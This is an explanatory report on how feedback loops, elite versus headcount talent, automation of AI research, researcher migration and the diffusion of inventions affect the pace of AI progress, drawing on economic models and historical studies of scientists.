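# Feedback loops in AI research: talent, automation and the pace of AI progress

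## What drives AI progress, and what counts as a feedback loop

AI progress is growth in what artificial intelligence systems can do. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic drive it by hiring researchers and engineers, buying computing power ("compute"), collecting data and, increasingly, running AI systems that do part of the research. AI systems therefore help to produce their own successors, and economists and computer scientists disagree about how much this matters. It might make progress accelerate even without more staff or chips, or only maintain the present pace as new ideas get harder to find.

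### How research becomes capability

Research effort produces better ways of training models. It includes the work of people and AI systems, and the compute they use for experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the result as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a laboratory can match last year's model with half the compute, its efficiency has doubled. They report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year.

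Efficiency has no effect without compute to apply it to. In the simplest model, the two multiply, and economists call their product effective compute. If a laboratory triples its efficiency and quadruples its training compute, it gets a model as good as one trained by the old methods with twelve times the original compute.

Capability itself is harder to measure, and two measures recur in this literature. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from Epoch's data implies that each doubling of effective compute corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 ECI points. For scale, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February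 2025, from the later Claude Opus 4.8.

The multiplication is a simplification, and it may overstate how much research contributes. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many past improvements help mainly in very large models. A laboratory that discovered such a method but could not get more chips would gain little from it.

### Three uses of compute

Companies use training compute to build the models they release. They use experimental compute to test ideas, which includes training small trial models, comparing methods and runs that fail. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers or write code for the company's own researchers. A company can often use much the same chips for all three, so it chooses how to divide them and can change the split.

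In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and about 10% for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Most of the compute in AI research is therefore an input to discovery, along with researchers, and a shortage of it could slow discovery even if researchers were plentiful.

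Much less is known about inference for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for its share of research spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not disclose the starting share, so the current share could still be small.

### Elasticity and the research equation

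Economists measure how strongly one of these quantities affects another using elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory with 100 researchers hires one more and its yearly output of improvements rises by 0.5%, the elasticity of improvements with respect to researchers is 0.5. If that value holds at every staff size, doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 41%, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

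Elasticities also multiply along a chain, which makes them convenient for studying loops. If a 1% increase in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% increase in capability raises research effort by 0.3%, then a 1% increase in efficiency raises research effort by 0.6%. Real elasticities need not stay constant. For example, a laboratory's hundredth researcher may add much less than earlier ones if there are no chips left for her experiments.

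The standard equation for research comes from the growth economist Charles I. Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe innovation in whole economies. Applied to AI, it reads:

new efficiency per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is research labour and A is the present level of algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to labour. It falls below one when extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, or when the work is hard to divide among more people. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. It is a net figure, because past discoveries also make new ones easier.

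Suppose λ and β both equal 0.5, and efficiency quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same. The yearly gain in efficiency doubles, since 4^0.5 is 2, but it is added to a base four times as large, so the percentage growth rate halves. To keep the old growth rate, the laboratory would need four times as many researchers.

Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of L^λ × A^(−β). With L fixed, growth slows if β is positive, holds steady if β is zero, and speeds up if β is negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put β clearly above zero, meaning that steady progress in those industries has taken more and more research.

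The values for AI are much less settled. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average earlier estimates from three subfields of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above one is odd because it would mean that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. It may partly result from the method, which uses the number of authors on published papers as a proxy for labour. The ratio of λ to β, known as the returns to research effort, matters greatly once AI systems can supply the labour themselves.

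### How fast the inputs and efficiency are growing

Cunningham and colleagues gathered the published growth estimates. The table gives each as a yearly multiple, so that 3× means a tripling every year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, pretraining only | About 3×; a rival estimate gives 1.5× for small models and 2.5× for the largest | The gain depends on the size of the model |
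| Algorithmic efficiency, all stages of training | 3.5× to 10× | Developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2× to 3× | Counts cover all employees, not researchers alone |
| AI chip capacity | About 3.3× | Covers every use of the chips, not research alone |
| Training compute of notable models | 4× to 5× | Data since 2024 are scarce |

(Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools.)

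Efficiency is the least certain of these figures. Estimates range from 3× to 10× a year, which over two years compounds to a gain of ninefold or a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6.3× a year. The uncertainty is partly due to the fact that nobody observes efficiency directly. Analysts estimate how much capability should have risen from extra compute alone and attribute the rest to better algorithms, so any error about compute leads to an error about algorithms. It is also unclear which gains to count, since some advances make models cheaper to train and others make them cheaper to run, and the two don't necessarily improve together.

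The staff figures are more reliable as counts, but they include all employees, not just researchers. A company that triples its headcount may have added mostly salespeople or engineers who serve customers. Similarly, the total stock of AI chips is estimated to double roughly every seven months, but that estimate doesn't show how many of the chips run experiments.

It is also hard to estimate λ and β from this record because staff, chips and efficiency have all been growing at roughly similar speeds, which makes it difficult to tell which input produced the gains. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from this period may attribute to research progress that needed the growing supply of compute. If so, research alone would achieve less than one would expect from the historical figures.

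### Four notions that people run together

Arguments about AI improving AI often slide between four different claims.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. In the main AI loop, greater efficiency improves capability, greater capability increases research effort, and more research effort improves efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies have some kind of feedback loop, so we can infer very little about the speed of progress from the presence of one.

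Cunningham and colleagues define *the ability to automate research* as the point at which AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. People might still do much of the research after that point, because companies adopt new tools slowly or because regulators require human staff.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that the growth rate of AI capability rises while outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay fixed. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (November 2026) reported a METR finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast that year on certain tasks as in previous years, and that greater use of AI in research might account for about 80% of the speed-up. Even if the estimate is right, it does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, which would require progress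 to keep speeding up with outside inputs fixed.

*Intelligence explosion* has two definitions. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the mathematical sense, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if capability first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen months. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, no physical process could complete them, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. This report uses Chan and colleagues' definition because it is more useful for asking what might happen in the world.

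None of these claims follows automatically from the one before it. The most contested step is the one from automated research to an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the hypothesis that AI systems able to handle the whole development cycle would quickly build better ones, which would build better ones still. Whether that happens depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and on whether progress is limited by compute or by a task that still needs humans. Partial automation might be enough for acceleration if it made research respond strongly enough to each gain in capability. An acceleration could also fade after a few doublings, far short of an explosion.

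A feedback loop does not always lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Engineers use chip-design software to lay out new processors, which then run the software faster and so help with the next design. Chan and colleagues mention this as an ordinary feedback loop, and it has existed for decades. But the software never took over all of the engineers' work, and keeping up the same pace of progress took more and more researchers, because the problems got harder faster than the tools improved. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may be different because, as AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. That is a reason to expect a stronger loop, though its strength still has to be measured.

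### From Good's machine to "recursive self-improvement"

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His premises provide a feedback loop and the ability to automate research, but whether an explosion follows also depends on something they leave open, which is whether a 10% improvement in a machine's design ability makes the next 10% easier or harder to achieve.

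Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, extended Good's argument in 2001 and 2008. He popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. According to a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel, in 2008 he used it to mean an AI using its current intelligence to improve the cognitive machinery that produces that intelligence. The process in laboratories in 2026 is less direct, as one generation of models writes code and runs experiments that help people train the next.

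People have since applied the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to nearly everything in this area. Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* surveyed its uses in a July 2026 note for METR. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it whenever a model's capabilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it to mean fully autonomous improvement.

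Governments and policy researchers also use the phrase inconsistently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses it for full automation with no human intervention, and adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used it in much the same way when he warned a parliamentary committee about systems that "could build themselves without human control" (ITPro, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), applies it to AI systems that merely contribute to their own improvement.

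Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on the definition. It has been under way for years on the loosest definition, but on the strict one it had not publicly begun by October 2026, when Sarma and colleagues wrote that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether it has begun there. The METR note drops the phrase as a technical term for this reason, and focuses instead on how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

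## Whether AI progress depends on a few elite researchers

The research equation represents labour as a single quantity, L, which assumes that all researchers are equally productive. AI companies seem to think otherwise, since they have offered some researchers many times what they pay others. If a few dozen people account for most of the progress, staff growth at the leading laboratories is a poor guide to the pace of research, and the effect of automation would depend heavily on which researchers AI systems can replace.

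### Three claims about talent

"Progress depends on talent" can mean that progress depends on the number of researchers (the headcount claim), on their average skill (the average-skill claim), or on a very small group at the top whose ideas and choices of direction everyone else carries out (the elite claim). In their pure forms, the claims lead to different predictions for a laboratory with 1,000 researchers.

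| Event | Headcount claim | Average-skill claim | Elite claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten best researchers leave | Almost no change | Small loss | Large loss |
| A hundred ordinary researchers leave | Noticeable loss | Little change | Almost no change |
| Hiring doubles the staff | Clear gain, whoever joins | No gain unless the newcomers are better; a loss if the company lowers its bar | Little gain unless somebody exceptional is among them |
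| Compute doubles | Gain until there are too few people to run the experiments | Gain depends on how well a typical researcher uses experiments | Gain as long as the top few have more good ideas than chips to test them |

If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people picked at random is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 2,000 about 3.4. Doubling the staff therefore hardly raises the ability of the best researcher. Research output is much more skewed than a bell curve, so the real gain could be larger, but a company that believed progress depends on a few elite researchers would still search for exceptional people instead of hiring in bulk.

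AI progress presumably depends on both the number of researchers and the skill of a few, but data on AI companies can't yet separate the two. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected staff numbers and wages for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far labour can substitute for compute. Their model assumes that all labour is of the same quality, so their estimates reflect the number of researchers but not differences in skill. Their headcounts also don't distinguish researchers from product and operations staff. With 27 yearly observations, they could hardly have done a much more detailed analysis.

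### What the pay offers show

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new "superintelligence" group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer replied that such sums were for a handful of senior roles. The *New York Times* later reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher.

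The results were mixed. A few recruits left within weeks, and in October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division while sparing the new elite team. That choice is good evidence that Meta's managers believed progress depends on a few elite researchers, but weaker evidence that it does.

Staff also take a large share of the budget. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models, among them GPT-4. If companies spend until the last dollar on staff buys as much progress as the last dollar on compute, each one's share of the cost indicates how strongly progress responds to it. A staff share of 40% would mean that 1% more labour increases progress about two thirds as much as 1% more compute. But a bidding war raises the staff share without adding research, and the split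 may have changed a lot since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending between people, data and compute among the biggest unknowns about AI laboratories.

High pay is evidence against the pure headcount claim, because nobody would pay $100 million for an interchangeable worker, but it doesn't show that the field would slow down without the person who receives it. Suppose two companies have an even chance of winning a market worth $10 billion in profit. A certain researcher would raise a company's chance to 52% by joining it, or lower it to 48% by joining the rival. Each company should be willing to pay up to $400 million for her, which is four percentage points of $10 billion. Yet the breakthrough might arrive in the same month whichever company she chose, or a few weeks later if she had retired. The offer reflects her value to one company, and most of that value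 comes at the rival's expense.

The scale of spending on research also raises pay. If a company spends $10 billion a year on experiments, somebody who makes them 1% more useful is worth $100 million a year to it. That would justify a very large salary, but a 1% improvement hardly means that progress depends on that person.

### What happens when leading scientists disappear

Removing leading researchers at random and seeing what happens to everyone else would be more informative. Economists have found two historical events that approximate this experiment.

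In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The researchers followed 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor at American medical schools, and compared each bereaved coauthor with a similar scientist whose star collaborator had lived. Each star had about 47 such coauthors on average. If these were equally productive, the lost output after each death equaled that of roughly two to four coauthors, in addition to the star's own.

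Azoulay and colleagues found that output fell more among coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's, which suggests that they had depended on the star for ideas. It didn't fall more among coauthors of stars with influence over research funding, which is evidence against stars mattering mainly for their connections. These findings favour the elite claim over the headcount claim, though output fell by only 5% to 8%.

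The effect on a whole field looks different. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died. After the deaths, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years the newcomers had made up the shortfall. Their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited, and most didn't build on the star's work. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have kept outsiders away.

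So the people around a star can suffer a lasting loss even when the field does not. This is less clear in AI. The 2019 study warns against applying its results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where a few large teams share very expensive equipment. Leading AI laboratories are more like those teams than like a medical school. An outsider with a better idea for training large models may have no chips to test it on.

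The other event was the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scientists after 1933. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared German and Austrian departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few. He also compared departments by how much Allied bombing damaged their buildings in the Second World War. The loss of scientists varied widely even within a university. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists.

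According to Waldinger's 2012 draft, a department's output fell by 0.2 standard deviations when dismissals removed 10% of its scientists, and by 0.05 when bombing destroyed 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980. Losing one scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for the loss of any scientist.

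*Peer effects in science* (2011), which uses the same dismissals, finds no evidence that the remaining professors did worse after losing local colleagues, even very distinguished ones. A separate version of that study suggests that professors depended on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked, while PhD students depended on the local faculty. Waldinger traces much of the lasting damage to recruitment, because departments that had lost their best people then hired weaker ones.

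The top scientists mattered partly because they attracted other good people to their departments, an effect that takes years to show. The elite claim usually suggests a different kind of dependence. The departments' losses also can't be used to measure how much world science lost, because most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and most of those who did found posts at foreign universities.

### Simultaneous discovery, departures and DeepSeek

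Researchers often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which would be rare if progress depended on particular people. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922, including calculus and natural selection. One example in AI is the variational autoencoder, a way of training a network to generate new images. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam published it in December 2013, and a team at DeepMind published essentially the same method a few weeks later.

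Such cases show that no single person was indispensable. A small group may still be, because the people who make the same discovery at the same time usually all belong to that group. If the Amsterdam and DeepMind teams had both worked on something else, the method might have taken years longer to develop.

Departures from laboratories are a more direct test. During 2024 OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; its chief technology officer, Mira Murati; its co-founder John Schulman; and Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper. These departures had no obvious effect on the company's releases that year. It released its first reasoning model, o1, in September and announced a much stronger successor, o3, in December.

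This is evidence against a strong form of the elite claim, under which such losses should have done immediate harm, but we can learn little from it about slower effects. OpenAI's credits for o1 list Sutskever among the foundational contributors, so the company was still using work he had done before he left. If recruitment suffers in the way Waldinger found, the harm would appear several years later, when it would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Most of the people who left went on doing AI research elsewhere, so the field as a whole hadn't lost them.

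People who think elite talent is overrated often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as o1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that his staff were not mysterious geniuses and included many recent graduates and doctoral students. In a 2025 report for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied the more than 200 researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work, and that nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions.

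DeepSeek's success shows that a laboratory can get near the frontier without hiring famous people away from its American competitors. But the young graduates it hired came largely from China's best universities and were chosen from an enormous pool of applicants, so they may well have been exceptional. They also already knew from OpenAI's work that reasoning models worked, and it can take much less judgement to pursue a proven approach than to choose an untested one. The DeepSeek case is evidence against the importance of reputation and experience, but it provides little evidence about the importance of ability.

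### The slow-corporations thought experiment

Automation might bring a workforce far larger, faster and perhaps better than any that has existed, and none of this evidence covers that case. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), imagine the opposite, a much worse workforce. They compare three companies with the same total compute, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 chip.

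| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Skill | All at the median of a leading AI company | The mix a leading company would get by expanding fast | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

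AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp by at least as much as NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp, so it should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp is hopeless but AutomatedCorp is only modestly better than NormalCorp has to explain why labour would stop mattering at just the level today's companies happen to have.

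The guess is less extreme than it sounds. AutomatedCorp has 50 times the staff and 50 times the working time, or 2,500 times as much labour. If this makes progress 20 times as fast, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour is only about 0.38, and counting any gain in skill would lower it further. Greenblatt and Lifland also allow for the difficulty of dividing work among more people. They treat a fivefold increase at the low end of the staffing range and a fiftyfold increase at the high end as each worth roughly a factor of three.

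The argument relies on two intuitions. The first, which most people readily accept, is that SlowCorp would do very badly. The second is that if less labour hurts a lot, more should help a lot. Greenblatt and Lifland defend this symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose best researchers are only as good as our median. Our laboratories would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could give the same general reasons we do for doubting that such laboratories would be much faster. Without specific evidence about where more labour stops helping, our doubts are no better grounded than theirs.

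Critics have mostly disputed the symmetry. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of her wheat, but a hundred times the usual water helps her little because land becomes the limit. Greenblatt and Lifland raise this objection themselves. They reply that compute in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without one input making the other useless, so the balance between them can't be that delicate. A reader commenting on *Slow corporations* answered that the models grew too, so the number of experiments near the size of the best models never rose in the same way. The dispute depends on how far labour can substitute for compute, which needs separate evidence.

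Another reader objected to the intuition about SlowCorp. It has 625,000 chips for each researcher, against NormalCorp's 2,500, and a week is too short for an ordinary large training run. The reader argued that SlowCorp would do badly if it appeared today, because current methods suit the current ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had so few people and so many chips would have automated its experiments long ago and might do much better. I find this the most persuasive objection, because it weakens the one premise that nearly everybody accepts. But by the same reasoning, a company that had time to adapt to 200,000 tireless researchers would use them better than one that acquired them overnight.

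The experiment changes the number, speed and skill of researchers at once, so it can't show which of them matters. The changes in skill are also asymmetrical, since SlowCorp loses its best researchers but keeps its median, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of the best without making the best any better. Greenblatt and Lifland concede that a company might gain a great deal from its first few excellent researchers and much less from thousands more, which is the difference most relevant to whether progress depends on an elite few.

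### What elite scarcity would mean for automation

Suppose the scarce input to AI research is the judgement of the best researchers, who decide which problems to work on and which results to believe. Laboratories would then already have plenty of the labour supplied by AI systems that write code and run experiments as well as an ordinary engineer, so these systems would help mainly by freeing the best researchers' time. If those researchers spend half their week on routine work, AI systems that took over all of it would double the time they have for judgement, but running more copies could not increase it further. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that human labour could remain a bottleneck if AI systems lack research taste.

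AI systems that matched the best researchers would remove this limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if such systems cost no more to run than today's, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The company now employs thousands of people of all levels. How much this would help depends on why elite judgement is scarce. A million copies could help a lot if good researchers lack the time to pursue all their ideas. But if their value lies in a few decisions a year about the direction of a whole laboratory, one copy could make those decisions and the others would add little, except by working faster or checking one another. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots. Greenblatt and Lifland assume for their argument that developers will have overcome this problem.

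If progress depends on a few elite researchers, it is harder to predict its future speed from present experience. A laboratory could hand over most of its coding to AI systems and see only a modest gain, then a much larger one once the systems were good enough to choose the experiments. If progress depends on the number of researchers instead, the gains would come earlier and more gradually, as each additional system added labour.

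## How talent inflows and the spread of inventions reinforce each other

People drove a feedback loop in AI progress long before AI systems did any research. A striking result attracts money and students, some of them become researchers, and their results attract more. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, AlexNet. Google bought their small company within months, and other technology companies began building their own research groups.

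The loop is stronger when inventions spread. A student who can read the papers and download a working model can contribute sooner, and she takes what she has learned with her when she changes jobs. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes the career of Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote widely cited papers as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot releases its Kimi models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and American start-ups now build products on them.

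### When the talent loop would accelerate progress

Suppose research labour, L, responds to algorithmic efficiency, A, with an elasticity ψ (psi), so that L is proportional to A^ψ. In the research equation, the growth rate of A is L^λ × A^(−β). Substituting for L gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λψ−β)

The formula is this report's own illustration, but it follows a general rule from Cunningham and colleagues. To find the total strength of several loops, one multiplies the elasticities along each path from present efficiency to new efficiency, then adds the products. Growth accelerates if the total exceeds one. Here the direct path has a strength of 1−β and the path through researchers a strength of λψ, so the total exceeds one only if λψ is greater than β.

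If λ and β are both 0.5, ψ must be above 1, meaning each doubling of efficiency must more than double the number of researchers. If ψ is 0.5, quadrupling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and the growth rate falls by 29%, compared with 50% if the number of researchers were fixed. The talent loop can therefore help a lot while progress still slows down. With the averages for λ and β that Chan and colleagues compiled, the threshold for ψ is lower, at about 0.72.

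Even above the threshold, this would not be self-sustaining acceleration as defined earlier, because it would need a growing supply of human researchers from outside.

Growth rates give a rough estimate of ψ. Each year, staff at leading laboratories have grown by a factor of 2 to 3 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.5 to 10, which implies a ψ between 0.3 and 0.9. The field as a whole has grown much more slowly. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, rose from 6,743 in 2019 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 21% a year. If the number of researchers grew at that rate, ψ was only 0.1 to 0.2. Both estimates treat all growth in labour as a response to better algorithms, but cheap capital and more chips also attracted people, so the true ψ may be lower.

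### Why the supply of people responds slowly

A doctorate takes about five years. If efficiency triples every year, it grows 243-fold in that time. Companies can avoid some of this delay by hiring physicists, mathematicians and software engineers, who need less training. But their number is limited, other industries want them too, and those who join later are probably less suited to the work than those who joined first.

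Immigration rules also limit the inflow of talent, regardless of how fast AI advances. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, is capped at 85,000 a year for companies across all industries. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing student visas after 2018, which left many Chinese researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees and stay.

When a laboratory hires a researcher away from a rival by offering higher pay, the total number of researchers stays the same. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 publicly reported moves by 31 researchers among five laboratories between January 2025 and August 2026, none of which added anyone to the five laboratories' combined staff. The list surely misses many other moves. A move can still raise total output if the new employer has more chips for the researcher's experiments. Over several years,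 high pay can also attract students and people from fields such as finance into AI research.

Revenue has responded to AI progress much more strongly than staff numbers have. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to the company's stock-market filing, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while its headcount had grown a little more than fivefold. A shortage of talent explains only some of the difference, since Anthropic says its AI model Claude lets small teams do work that once needed larger ones.

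### Staff growth and international flows

The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its headcount has grown about 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2024. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during 2026.

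The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Postings are an imperfect guide, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Comparing companies is also difficult, because Epoch AI's *AI Companies* database counts only staff in the main AI division at a company like Google, but everyone at OpenAI, including support staff.

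The United States still has the most AI talent in the available data, but its net inflow has fallen sharply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the number of AI authors and inventors there at 220,520. The twelve-month rolling average of net inflow (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, as the averaging suggests, the country had a net gain of only about 300 people in 2025, or 0.14% of its total.

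Stanford HAI says the number of researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. However, the underlying chart shows net flow, so more departures could account for some of the drop. The data also leave out China, the most important country for this question. And a move from Toronto to San Francisco relocates a researcher's work without changing the number of researchers worldwide.

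Sheehan and Zhuang provide some of the missing evidence on China. In their sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten included founders of two start-ups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors, so they may have disproportionate influence.

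This high retention rate applies to people who had already settled in the United States, and the next generation may be choosing differently. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that more Chinese researchers are staying in China from the start, though they describe the data as limited. Much of the shift may have occurred because China is training more researchers, in which case the world's supply has grown while America's share has shrunk.

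### How inventions spread

AI inventions used to spread mainly through publication. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used that design. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding the size, training data and training compute of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the training code, and made the code fully open source for only four.

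Several Chinese companies still publish their methods in detail. DeepSeek described a more efficient way of handling long texts in 2024, and Moonshot used it in its Kimi K2 model the following year without needing to hire anyone from DeepSeek.

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. The law affects how soon they can take it to a rival. California, where most leading American laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Trade-secret law still forbids departing employees to take confidential files. In Britain, according to press reports, Google DeepMind has held some staff to non-competes of up to a year, which is long enough for much of what they know to become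 outdated.

Researchers also carry knowledge across borders when they move. An updated Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's researchers found that the 80 who had ever had an American affiliation were the most cited group, and that most of them now work in China. DeepSeek could have learned much from published work, but these researchers also had direct experience of American laboratories and universities.

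A company can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to turn a small open model into a passable chatbot, Alpaca, using 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that such models copied the stronger model's style better than its knowledge. Later efforts worked better. In 2025 DeepSeek made several much smaller models good at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own R1 model.

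Distillation is hard to prevent, because anyone who pays for access to a model can collect its answers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. The article suggests that these customers probably include rival laboratories training on Claude's answers, but this is the journalist's inference, and customers can break the terms in many other ways.

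### How fast they spread, and who benefits

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In late 2024 it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark, but it used a different method, so the two estimates are hard to compare. The lag in practice may be longer than four months, because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests and leading laboratories may use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them.

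Patent citations suggest that inventions spread much more slowly, but they are a poor guide to how soon a competing laboratory can use an idea. Stanford HAI found that most AI patents receive their first citation from a later patent within two to three years. This measure includes a long administrative delay, because patent offices usually publish applications only 18 months after filing.

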